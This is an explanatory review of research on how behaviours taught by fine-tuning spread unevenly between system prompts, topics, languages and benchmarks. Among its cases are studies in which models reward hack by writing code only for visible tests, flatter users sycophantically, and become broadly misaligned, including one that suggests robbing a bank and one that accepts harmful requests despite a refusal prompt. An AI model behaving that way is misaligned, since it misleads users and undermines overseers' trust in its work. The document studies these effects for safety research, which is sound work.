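# Directional asymmetry in how fine-tuned behaviors spread between contexts

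## What it means for a behavior to spread more one way than the other

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of material until it behaves the way they want. This training takes place in a particular context, such as one set of instructions, one topic, or one language. The new behavior often appears in other contexts too, and how far it spreads can depend on where it was trained. Under directional asymmetry, a behavior trained in context A can appear strongly in context B, while the same behavior trained in B barely appears in A. Researchers have documented this mostly in task skills such as mathematics, and there is less evidence for it in habits of style and harmful behavior.

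### The goblin habit

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) describes a well-documented case of spread. ChatGPT had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose more sharply with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Choosing Nerdy added a system prompt (text that the model processes before the user's first message) with instructions to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage that style in training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

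Two kinds of fine-tuning come into the story. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example answers and adjust it to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers of its own, a reward signal scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI has described running the two in that order, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, and the example answers for the supervised stage come from people or from existing models. (Many academic experiments use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It works with either kind of training.)

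OpenAI applied the creature-friendly reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Later training data also reinforced the verbal tic. Some answers rewarded for playfulness contained it, so the model produced it more often. Developers then reused model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the tic further. OpenAI found many such examples in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

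The loop makes the case harder to use as evidence about generalization. Once answers full of goblins are in the general training data, the model learns the habit directly in those other contexts, so the result no longer shows how far the habit would spread from training under Nerdy alone.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 26.7 times its proportionate share. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, about 0.34 times their proportionate share. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere.

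A habit can be that concentrated in one context and still have grown by nearly the same proportion in both. If it had started at 780 mentions per million responses under Nerdy and 10 per million elsewhere, and training had multiplied both by five, the ratio would still be 78 to 1. Yet the increase would be 3,120 per million under Nerdy and 40 per million elsewhere. Whether that counts as complete spread or almost none depends on whether growth is measured as a ratio or a difference.

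PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports, from a chart in OpenAI's post, that goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under Default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. These proportions are far from equal, but they compare two released products, whose users had picked their personality and may well have asked for different things. OpenAI's remark about equal proportions concerned samples it tracked during training, which are better evidence that training caused the spread. The chart loosely suggests that playful personalities picked up more of the habit than businesslike ones.

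OpenAI's evidence only covers spread from Nerdy to other contexts. OpenAI did not report rewarding mentions of goblins under Professional and then counting them under Nerdy, so its account cannot establish an asymmetry. The habit might have spread just as far from Professional, or farther. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the missing test on small open models. They taught a goblin habit under a different system prompt each time and tested each resulting model under the others. How far the habit spread varied widely with the training prompt.

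### The transfer matrix

A context is the setting in which someone trains or tests a model, and researchers have divided settings in different ways. Zhao and colleagues define it by the system prompt. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separates the topic of a request (medicine, finance, sports) from the task (advice, tutoring, critique, summarization), since a medical question can ask for advice or for a summary. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) combines tasks with languages. An experimenter can change the system prompt and keep every test question the same, but moving from advice to summarization changes the questions and therefore the difficulty of the test.

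The results for any set of contexts fit in a table called the transfer matrix. Each row is a source, the context in which the experimenter trains the model, and each column is a target, a context in which the experimenter then measures the behavior. The entry T(A,B) is the rate of the behavior in B after training in A, minus its rate in B before training.

In an invented example, a developer teaches a model to end its answers with a proverb, which it never did before. One copy learns this as a plain assistant, another while playing a pirate, and a third while acting as a legal adviser. The entries are increases in percentage points.

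| Trained in ↓, tested in → | Plain | Pirate | Legal | Source breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Pirate | 10 | 90 | 6 | 8 |
| Legal | 20 | 50 | 90 | 35 |
| **Target receptivity** | 15 | 55 | 23 | |

The diagonal cells, all 90, show the effect of training on the context where it took place. The other cells show transfer. A context's source breadth is the average of its row, leaving out the diagonal cell, and measures how much a behavior learned there appears elsewhere. For the plain assistant, it is (60 + 40)/2 = 50. A context's target receptivity is the average of its column, again leaving out the diagonal cell, and measures how much the context changes when training happens elsewhere. For the pirate, it is (60 + 50)/2 = 55. Both are per-context scores, meaning that each is a single number for one context rather than for a pair.

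Directional asymmetry belongs to a pair. It is the difference

D(A,B) = T(A,B) − T(B,A),

so D(Plain, Pirate) is 60 − 10 = 50 points, and D(Pirate, Plain) is −50. Averaged over all its partners, a context's D equals its breadth minus its receptivity. For the plain assistant that is 50 − 15 = 35, which is also the average of its two differences, 50 with the pirate and 20 with the legal adviser.

Zhao and colleagues report a related quantity called narrowness, which is the behavior's rate in its training context minus its average rate in the other contexts. They exclude test prompts that explicitly ask for the behavior. In the invented table, narrowness is 40 for the plain assistant and 82 for the pirate. Because narrowness summarizes a single row, two training contexts can be equally narrow and still have a large D between them, if training in one spreads the behavior mostly to the other but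 training in the other spreads little back.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a real matrix in this format in *Beyond Scale and Generation*. They trained language models, each on one of nine datasets, to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, and tested every model on all nine. The OUT column averages each row without the diagonal, and the IN row averages each column.

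Their entries are ratios, though, calculated by dividing the score of the model from elsewhere by the score of a model trained on the target dataset itself, then multiplying by 100. Semi-Heter, a dataset of book records, has an incoming average of 141.2 for one type of model, more likely because its training data prepare models badly for its own test than because it is unusually receptive. In the test, 82% of the matching pairs combine attributes in ways that never occur in training. Models trained on Semi-Heter therefore do poorly on it, and the small denominator inflates the whole column.

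### Testing both directions

A fair test of both directions takes at least one training run per context. Each run starts from the same model and teaches the same behavior, using the same amount of data as far as possible. The experimenter then tests every resulting model in every context, and tests the starting model the same way for a baseline. With *n* contexts, that means *n* runs, *n*² test results and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Dymkiewicz and colleagues crossed four benchmarks with eleven languages and used all 44 combinations as both sources and targets, which gives 946 pairs. They did this for nine models, with three runs for each source.

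When a study leaves out part of the design, the reverse direction usually goes unmeasured. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) describes fine-tuning a small Llama model on one dataset at a time and testing it on ten tasks. Training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 9.78% to 44.96% and lowered accuracy at judging the sentiment of one set of product reviews from 63.55% to 46.10%. The results table has no column for testing on MetaMath, so it doesn't show how sentiment training affects accuracy on MetaMath.

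The common starting point matters because the order of training also has an effect. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on science questions. Training on mathematics afterwards lowered the score to 25.4%, while training on mathematics first raised it to 40.8%. The source and target are the same in both cases, but whether the mathematics training helped or hurt depended on which training came last. If one model were reused for both runs, a comparison of A-to-B with B-to-A would confuse the effect of order with the effect of direction.

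A difference in dose could also explain an asymmetry. Dose is how strongly the behavior took hold in the source, whether measured in examples, training steps or the resulting rate. Every diagonal entry in the invented table is 90, so weak training cannot explain why so little of the behavior spread from the pirate to the plain assistant. Weak training might be the explanation if the pirate run had stopped at 45.

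Most published grids that come near this standard measure task accuracy, including the work on languages, database records and science questions. Two other examples are *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), where mathematics training improved puzzle-solving and often reduced coding performance, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), where mathematics, code and science gained more from training on other domains than logic, simulation and tabular tasks did. Accuracy is convenient to measure, but it can fall as well as rise, because a model may already have most of a skill and training elsewhere can damage it. A habit like the proverbs starts near zero, so it has almost no room to fall.

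Fewer grids exist for behaviors. The best-known work on how bad behavior spreads is about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. In one experiment from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. OpenAI trained models on wrong answers in many narrow topics but scored them all on the same general questions. These scores roughly measure how broadly the behavior spreads from each topic, but they don't measure spread in the reverse direction.

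Askin and colleagues measured spread in both directions. They crossed three topics with four tasks, made a model misaligned in each of the 12 combinations, and tested each model in all 12, counting answers that were harmful or untruthful but still coherent. The 12 tests are still not equivalent, because a question about a risky financial decision leaves much more room for a plausible bad answer than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics does.

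*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a smaller grid covering gender equality, privacy and safety. Most of the effects appeared when a model was trained and tested on the same topic. The main exception was privacy on the Llama models. In one of them, training on safety raised the rate of privacy misalignment to 13%, while training on privacy did not substantially raise safety misalignment. This is at most weak evidence of asymmetry, since it is a single result and the effect is small.

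### Four explanations

The behavior spreads by 60 points from the plain assistant to the pirate but by only 10 points in the other direction. This may be because training in any other context easily changes the pirate. Dymkiewicz and colleagues lean toward a similar explanation for languages, because they found that properties of the target language accounted for most of the variation in how strongly skills transferred.

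Training the plain assistant may instead spread any behavior widely, whatever the target. Zhao and colleagues argue for a version of this idea, in which the default persona underlies all the others. The default persona is the character a chat model shows when no system prompt specifies another. The invented table fits both ideas, since its plain assistant has the highest breadth and its pirate has the highest receptivity.

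The asymmetry may instead come from a pair-specific effect that the two contexts' scores do not predict. In Siboni and Rostami (2026), *A helps B while B hurts A*, training on definitions helped a model with questions that chain several facts together, but training on those questions made it worse at definitions. Resemblance between two contexts cannot produce such a gap by itself, because it is equal in both directions and cancels out when T(B,A) is subtracted from T(A,B).

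The remaining possibility is that the experimenter treated the two directions unequally, by training the behavior more strongly in one source context or by using a test in one target context that left the behavior more room to appear.

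## The view that some contexts are easier to change from outside

Suppose the spread of a behavior depends only on the context where it arrives. Each context B would have a fixed receptivity r(B), and training in any other context would change B by that amount, so T(A,B) = r(B). The direction then follows by subtraction:

D(A,B) = r(B) − r(A).

On this view, a behavior would always spread more toward the more receptive context of a pair. Every entry in a column of the transfer matrix would be the same, but the number would differ between columns. The pirate column in the invented table comes close to this, since the proverb habit spread to the pirate by 60 points from the plain assistant and by 50 from the legal adviser.

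There are ordinary reasons to expect some contexts to be easier to change from outside. A model may already be close to having a skill in one context, so that almost any related training brings it out there. Or a context may give the model more opportunities to show the behavior.

### Eleven languages

The best evidence for this view comes from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, who used nine open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to build a grid of benchmarks and languages. The four benchmarks are ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions; Global-MMLU, which covers knowledge of many subjects; HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene; and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

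For each combination of benchmark and language, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model with LoRA on a small training set (270 questions, or 193 for Global-MMLU). They then tested it on 400 questions from each combination. The test questions were translations of one another, so only the wording differed between languages. The researchers recorded the change in accuracy from the original model in percentage points and counted a fall of a point or more as harm.

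Accuracy rose by an average of 1.25 points when only the language changed and about 0.8 points when only the benchmark changed. Of the results when only the language changed, about two thirds were gains and 7.1% were harmful. In a smaller comparison using three of the models, harm was about equally common whether the benchmark changed (7.6% of results) or only the language did (8.3%).

These effects are small but vary considerably between target languages. Dymkiewicz and colleagues call source breadth a donor score and target receptivity a recipient score. Their language scores, with the benchmark held fixed, are as follows.

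| Language | Target receptivity (recipient score) | Source breadth (donor score) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.13 | 1.18 |
| Italian | 1.69 | 1.24 |
| German | 1.46 | 1.27 |
| English | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Portuguese | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| Chinese | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Arabic | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Indonesian | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| French | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| Hindi | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Bengali | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Receptivity ranges from 0.60 to 2.13, while breadth ranges only from 0.97 to 1.53, so the language tested mattered more than the language used for training. The difference is clearest between Spanish and Bengali, since every language in the grid raised Spanish scores more than any language raised Bengali scores. Hindi helped Spanish least but still raised its scores by 1.44 points, while English helped Bengali most and raised its scores by only 0.91.

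The pattern partly follows language families. The four Romance languages have an average receptivity of 1.52, against 0.72 for Hindi and Bengali, while the two groups' average breadths are closer, at 1.35 and 0.98. French is an exception, with a lower receptivity than Arabic, Chinese or Indonesian. The amount of text a model has seen in a language can't fully explain the pattern either, because English has a much lower receptivity than Spanish.

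Spanish scores rose most after training in two close relatives, Italian (2.90 points) and Portuguese (2.99 points). But close relatives, which make up three of its ten sources, don't fully explain why Spanish scores highly. The seven sources outside the Romance family raised Spanish scores by 1.85 points on average, more than any other language's average gain from all its sources.

Starting accuracy is unlikely to account for much of the pattern, even though a low score leaves more room to improve. It predicts the wrong order for languages. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that small models score substantially lower in Bengali than in Spanish, so Bengali should have had more to gain. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also checked for this effect in the first version of their paper (November 2025), which covered seven models and a wider set of benchmarks.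 When only the language changed, gains rose by about half a point for every ten points of initial accuracy. When the benchmark changed, they fell by about 0.8 points for every ten. Starting accuracy explained less than 5% of the variation in either case.

Protasov (2024), in *Super donors and super recipients*, found a related result in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Some languages benefit from pretraining on almost any other language, similar or not. Protasov also found languages that help almost all the others, so the results support differences in how broadly sources transfer as much as differences in how receptive targets are.

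### How much of the variation belongs to the target

Dymkiewicz and colleagues put a number on the target's importance by splitting up the variation in their results. They fitted a statistical model in which each result is a sum:

change = overall average + model effect + source effect + target effect + remainder.

All the variation would come from the target if every source raised Spanish by 2 points and Bengali by 0.5, and all of it would come from the source if English raised every language by 2 points and Hindi raised every language by 0.5. In the data, when the benchmark stayed the same and the language changed, the target accounted for 75% of the variation and the source for 9%. When the language stayed the same and the benchmark changed, the target accounted for 49% and the source for 2%.

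The 75% figure is probably too high because it pools four benchmarks that responded very differently to training. When only the language changed, TruthfulQA scores rose by 3.91 points on average and HellaSwag scores fell by 0.03. The source and target always share a benchmark in those comparisons, so the gap between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag reflects what the model was trained on as much as what it was tested on. The calculation seems to have attributed most of that gap to the target.

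The figures for Global-MMLU alone are cleaner, because a single benchmark has no gap of this kind. The target accounted for 52.3% of the variation, the source for 14.2% and the choice of model for 16.6%. The target's share is still between three and four times the source's.

Three of the four benchmarks were machine-translated, and a poor translation into Bengali could make Bengali look unreceptive. But people translated or checked the fourth, Global-MMLU, and the target language still matters more than the donor language there. Translation does seem to affect individual languages' donor scores, since a language's donor score on Global-MMLU correlates only moderately (0.46) with its donor score on the machine-translated benchmarks.

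The target's lead over the source is less secure when the models, languages and benchmarks all change. The first version of the paper used a different set of each, and when only the language changed, Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that the target accounted for 30.6% of the variation in transfer and the source for 29.0%. They had also trained on both the questions and the answers, but later stopped training on the questions for three of the four benchmarks. The target's lead may therefore depend on the particular setup and training method. The models also agree only weakly on the exact ranking of targets. The percentages describe variation in transfer, so shares of the variation in D have to be calculated separately.

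The use of LoRA is a smaller concern. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the training on a subset of the grid, updating all of the model's weights, and the score changes correlated at 0.83 with those from LoRA. In about a third of cases, though, the two methods disagreed on whether a score rose or fell, so small individual entries are not very reliable.

### Four benchmarks

The asymmetries are larger between benchmarks than between most languages. The table gives the average change in points when the language stays the same.

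| Trained on ↓, tested on → | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | Global-MMLU | Source breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | – | −0.01 | 0.24 | 3.09 | 1.11 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.43 | – | 1.24 | 2.71 | 1.17 |
| HellaSwag | 0.36 | −0.15 | – | 2.55 | 0.92 |
| Global-MMLU | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.09 | – | 0.03 |
| **Target receptivity** | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.52 | 2.78 | |

Training on any of the other benchmarks raised Global-MMLU scores by 2.55 to 3.09 points, while training on Global-MMLU barely changed scores on the others. For example, training on ARC-Challenge raised Global-MMLU by 3.09 points, but training on Global-MMLU raised ARC-Challenge by only 0.14, so D(ARC-Challenge, Global-MMLU) is 2.95 points. TruthfulQA has the opposite profile, with the highest breadth and the lowest receptivity.

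Global-MMLU is a receptive target, which makes the other three contexts, especially TruthfulQA, look like good sources. Its column accounts for most of TruthfulQA's breadth and nearly all the breadth of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Without that column, the average for TruthfulQA falls to about 0.4 points, and the averages for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag fall to about 0.1. Global-MMLU's row leaves out its own column, so its average gets no such boost and it looks like a poor source by comparison.

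Donor and recipient scores can be misleading when they are calculated from raw performance instead of from changes in performance. Philippy and colleagues put worked examples in one language into the prompt and tested the model in another, with no fine-tuning. They found a correlation of −0.93 between a language's donor and recipient scores, which makes good targets look like bad sources. But they used raw performance, so a language that models handle well, such as English, raises the donor score of every language except itself. With this method, the correlation would be exactly −1 even if the source language made no difference.

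The benchmark table supports the target view better than its donor scores suggest, but it has problems that the language table doesn't, including a difference in training between benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, the researchers trained the model to reproduce the whole question and the full text of the answer. For the other three, they trained it only on the answer, which was a single letter. Each TruthfulQA example therefore gave the model much more to learn from. That might explain why TruthfulQA has the highest breadth, and why training on it in one language raised its scores in other languages by 3.91 points. It can't directly explain TruthfulQA's low receptivity, which was measured in models trained on the other three benchmarks.

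The 3.91 points also show that TruthfulQA scores are not hard to move in general. They rose in 96.8% of cases when the model trained on TruthfulQA in a different language, and barely changed when it trained on something else. The receptivity of −0.10 describes only how TruthfulQA scores change after training on these three other benchmarks. A study that trained on different sources might well have found TruthfulQA receptive.

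Training on Global-MMLU in one language raised Global-MMLU scores in other languages by only 0.69 points, and 21.5% of the results were harmful. Training on ARC-Challenge raised Global-MMLU scores far more. Perhaps the models learned little from Global-MMLU's smaller set of questions, so there was little to spread. Weak training in one direction could then account for part of the 2.95-point asymmetry, but it wouldn't explain why three quite different sources all raised Global-MMLU scores by similar amounts.

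All four tests are multiple choice, so the models may have learned something about picking an answer from a list. Practice with lettered options can't be the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA training included no lettered options and still raised Global-MMLU scores by 2.71 points. But every result in the grid is about choosing correct answers, and exam skills may spread easily to a context where a verbal habit or a tendency to give bad advice does not.

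### The room a prompt leaves for misalignment

For misalignment, the argument that some contexts are easier to change from outside rests on what Askin and colleagues call emergent misalignment (EM) surface. A prompt has a large EM surface if a model could easily give it an answer that is harmful or misleading but still coherent and on topic. The term refers to the opportunity for a misaligned answer, regardless of how much damage the answer would do.

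To measure it, they used 240 prompts on 29 topics, covering advice, tutoring, critique and summarization. Claude Opus 4.7 rated each prompt's surface as high, medium or low without seeing any model's answer. One high-surface prompt was "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" A medium one was about how four-year-olds understand death, and a low one was about which of a grandmother's rules for cooking steak are correct. The final set had 80 prompts at each level, balanced across the four tasks, so differences between levels could not simply reflect differences between tasks.

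Askin and colleagues then gave these prompts to models that they had fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad answers, and sampled four responses to each. Prompts with a higher rating generally drew more misaligned answers in all three models they tested, one each from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The rating depended only on the target prompt, not on which bad answers the model had learned from.

Differences in how often contexts allow a behavior can alone produce an asymmetry. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model give harmful advice whenever a question allows it, and that 60% of questions about relationships allow it but only 5% of questions about cooking do. A model that learned the behavior from cooking questions would show it in 60% of its answers about relationships, while one that learned it from relationship questions would show it in 5% of its answers about cooking. D would be 55 points,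 although both models had changed in the same way.

Whether this counts as receptivity depends partly on how the term is defined. In this example, the relationship questions are better than the cooking questions at revealing a change that has happened everywhere, but the model's behavior on them is no easier to change. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who wants to know where bad answers will turn up. It matters a great deal for explaining how the effects of training spread, because a better set of cooking questions might remove the asymmetry altogether.

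The evidence is also less independent than it looks, because asking a capable model how readily a prompt could draw a coherent harmful answer is close to asking it to predict the result. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the prompts it rated. The correlation is useful evidence that such predictions are broadly right, but it doesn't show what makes one prompt more exposed than another.

A separate experiment by Askin and colleagues illustrates how far one target can stand out and how much the source still matters. They first made a "teacher" model misaligned in a single topic and task, then trained a fresh "student" model to imitate it. The figures are the student's final rates of misaligned answers.

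| Where the teacher was misaligned | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Sports summarization | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Medical advice was the more affected target with either teacher. With the medical tutoring teacher, the student's misalignment rate was higher on medical advice than on medical tutoring itself, where it was 65.2%. Both results fit medical advice having a large EM surface. But the rate for each target also changed by a factor of three or four depending on the teacher, which a fixed receptivity can't explain. Part of the reason is that misalignment spreads more readily between some pairs of tasks than others.

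### Personas that reveal other personas

Further evidence comes from a remark in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) that personas that are hard to detect from prompts on other subjects are often good at revealing other personas. If so, some contexts would combine low breadth with high receptivity, and behavior would spread into them much more than out of them.

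They tested 36 personas, such as a Buddhist, a music lover and someone who wants power. In each test they instructed a Gemini model to take on one persona and compared its answers with those it gave without the instruction. The prompts asked the model to react to statements about the subjects of the other 35 personas. One language model described how the two sets of answers differed, and another judged whether the description matched the hidden persona. A persona's recoverability, roughly its breadth, is the share of other subjects whose prompts revealed it. Its elicitation power, roughly its receptivity, is the share of other personas revealed by prompts about its own subject.

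The remark fits their most striking example, the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, which had a recoverability of only 0.10 although prompts on its subject revealed 87% of the other personas. The personas opposed to immigration, opposed to abortion, and in favor of gun rights were similar, with recoverabilities between 0.38 and 0.46 and elicitation powers of at least 0.80.

Across all 36 personas, however, the relationship is weak. The correlation between recoverability and elicitation power in the published table is about −0.2, or about −0.1 without the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights. Two of the six personas with a recoverability below 0.50, the atheist and the one who wants to be more intelligent, had unremarkable elicitation powers of 0.47 and 0.62. Several personas scored highly on both measures, including the one that wants wealth, which had a recoverability of 0.81 and an elicitation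 power of 0.91.

Even the striking cases may not reflect how receptive the targets are. Pope and colleagues suggest that the model rarely expressed the anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigration personas because it was reluctant to adopt harmful views, which would make them weak sources whatever the target. A persona was also an instruction to the model when it was the source, but a set of statements on a subject when it was the target. Since no training took place, the scores indicate which questions are good at exposing an instruction, and they give only slight and indirect support to the view that some contexts are easier to change from outside.

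## The view that some training contexts spread behavior more widely

The direction of spread could equally come from the source. In the simplest version of this view, each context A has a fixed breadth b(A), and training there changes every other context by that amount. Then T(A,B) = b(A), and

D(A,B) = b(A) − b(B).

On this view, a behavior would always spread more from the broader context of a pair to the narrower one than the other way, and all entries in a row of the transfer matrix would be equal. The entries in the pirate row of the invented table are close to equal: proverbs taught to the pirate spread by 10 points to the plain assistant and by 6 to the legal adviser.

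For this view to be correct, training in some contexts has to change something the model uses everywhere, while training in others changes something it uses only there. The best-developed proposal is that the shared part is the model's default character.

### A default persona beneath the others

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a language model as learning to simulate many characters during pretraining. Later training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Zhao and colleagues add a hierarchy to a similar picture. In their Persona Hierarchy Model, a system prompt that asks for an angel or a merchant brings out a local persona, but the default persona still influences the answers. Changes to the default persona therefore affect answers under every prompt, while changes to only a local persona are mostly limited to its own prompt. The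 closer a prompt's persona is to the default, the more widely the effects of training under that prompt should spread.

They motivate the idea with a small experiment on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. Without a system prompt, the original model accepted none of the harmful requests tested. After fine-tuning without a system prompt, it accepted all of them. Under a safety prompt with instructions to refuse, the fine-tuned model accepted 26.2% of the requests, while the original model accepted none. The fine-tuning therefore changed the model's behavior even when it was instructed to refuse, although the safety prompt still blocked most of the effect.

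### Fifteen prompts and four behaviors

The main test covers four behaviors:

- **Goblin mentions.** The training answers all contain the word "goblin".
- **Concise reasoning.** The model learns from short solutions to mathematics problems.
- **Sycophancy.** In training, the user proposes a correct greatest common divisor and the model praises it. In testing the user is wrong, and the measure is how often the model agrees anyway.
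- **Reward hacking**, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Here the model writes code that handles only the test cases it can see.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for each combination of four behaviors and 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. For each behavior, they used the same training examples under every prompt. They tested each model under its training prompt and the others, then calculated the training prompt's narrowness, which is the behavior's rate under that prompt minus its average rate under the others. For concise reasoning, which has no rate, they used the percentage by which answers were shorter under the training prompt than under the others.

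They also needed a measure of how far each prompt's persona is from the default, and they took it before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through the model under each prompt and recorded the hidden state at the last position of the input. (A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given piece of text.) The average of these is the prompt's persona vector. The distance of prompt A from the default is then

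d(A) = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(v(A), v(default))],

where v is the persona vector at a layer. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Prompts farther from the default were narrower sources. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. This corresponds to about half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and about a third for Llama. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 for Qwen and 0.47 for Llama, so a few unusual prompts, such as a string of random characters, may be strengthening the relationship.

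The distance is a single number for each prompt, so it can't explain why one prompt is narrow for some behaviors and broad for others. A prompt describing a nerdy, playful mentor, similar to OpenAI's Nerdy personality, had a narrowness of 61.9 points for goblins but only 18.5 for reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues offer the distance only as a way to rank training contexts. In this small model, the goblin behavior taught under the Nerdy-like prompt largely stayed there, whereas OpenAI saw it rise elsewhere in ChatGPT by nearly the same proportion as under Nerdy.

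### From a broad source to a direction

The correlation alone can't establish a direction. Suppose behaviors spread between two prompts according to how similar the prompts are, and equally in both directions. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" would spread widely because it resembles many other prompts, while training under a prompt at the edge of the set, which resembles few others, would spread little. Narrowness would then rise with distance from the middle, as it does in the data, even though every D would be zero.

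Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps to settle this because it includes training under the default prompt alone and under three other prompts alone. The figures are rates in percent, averaged over the three prompts.

| Behavior | Trained under the default, tested under the three prompts | Trained under one of the three, tested under the same prompt | Trained under one of the three, tested elsewhere |
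|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | 40.2 | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Sycophancy | 60.5 | 67.1 | 46.1 |
| Reward hacking | 74.2 | 78.0 | 27.0 |

The goblin results show a real asymmetry. The last column is an average over many prompts. If the default prompt was one of them, as it was in the other goblin tests, and there were fewer than 20, then its own rate was below 10%, even if every goblin counted in that column appeared under it. The habit therefore spread at least 30 points more from the default to the three prompts than in the other direction. Weak training can't explain the difference, because the habit reached 63.8% under the prompts where the model learned it.

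The results for the other two behaviors are less clear. Their averages in the last column are high enough that the behaviors could have spread to the default prompt as much as from it, with the low scores all coming from other prompts. Sycophancy in particular spread widely from every prompt.

Prompts also differ as targets, though perhaps less than as sources. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems, under a prompt describing an expert programmer, with a grader that the model could exploit by writing its own test function. The rate of reward hacking rose from zero to 49.8% under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, 54.7% under a helpful assistant prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told the model not to reward hack. These differences are hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs. By contrast, the safety prompt in the motivating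 experiment blocked nearly three quarters of the change. Some prompts can evidently limit how much a behavior spreads to them, but telling the model to avoid the behavior doesn't guarantee this effect.

### Personas or unusual text

A simpler explanation for narrow sources is that the model ties a behavior to any distinctive text that accompanies it in training. An angel prompt would then confine a behavior only because the prompt is easy to recognize.

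An experiment by Zhao and colleagues counts against this view. They fine-tuned Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, then tested it for misalignment on general questions. Each conversation began with the same system message, which was an arbitrary code, a session number, a date in 2031, or a description of the model as a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy.

| System message in training | Misalignment with the message (%) | Average under other prompts (%) |
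|---|---|---|
| Session number | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Arbitrary code | 60.7 | 49.3 |
| Date | 60.8 | 40.3 |
| Homunculus | 67.0 | 27.7 |

The code and the session number are as easy to recognize as the homunculus message, but neither gives the model a character to play. Most of the misalignment learned with the code or the session number also appeared without them. Less of the misalignment learned with the homunculus message appeared without it, as the persona account predicts. But only one message describes a character, so the result could easily be specific to that character.

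Zhao and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of persona inside the models, using activation patching. While a fine-tuned model processed its input, they replaced its hidden states at one layer with those of the model before fine-tuning. If this reduced the behavior, the replaced states had been helping to produce it. They replaced the states either in the system prompt and the opening of the user's turn, or in the short marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every context.

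Replacing the states at the marker in a single middle layer lowered reward hacking from 72% to 46% in the model trained under the helpful assistant prompt. Across the goblin and reward hacking models, narrower habits depended more on the system prompt positions and broader ones more on the marker. The result for narrower habits isn't surprising, because a habit that appears only under one prompt has to draw on that prompt somehow. The result for broader habits is more informative, because it places them at a point that every context shares. These results don't establish whether the states there represent a persona or just a general tendency to produce the behavior.

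The same researchers also moved other contexts closer to the default, which made behavior spread more widely afterward. This is stronger evidence that distance from the default matters than a correlation would be.

### How well the model has learned the task

Contexts could share internal computations as well as personas. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a task well may use the same computation for it in every topic, so changing the computation in one topic would change it in all of them. A model that has learned a task poorly may rely on separate computations for each topic, so a change in one would not spread to the others.

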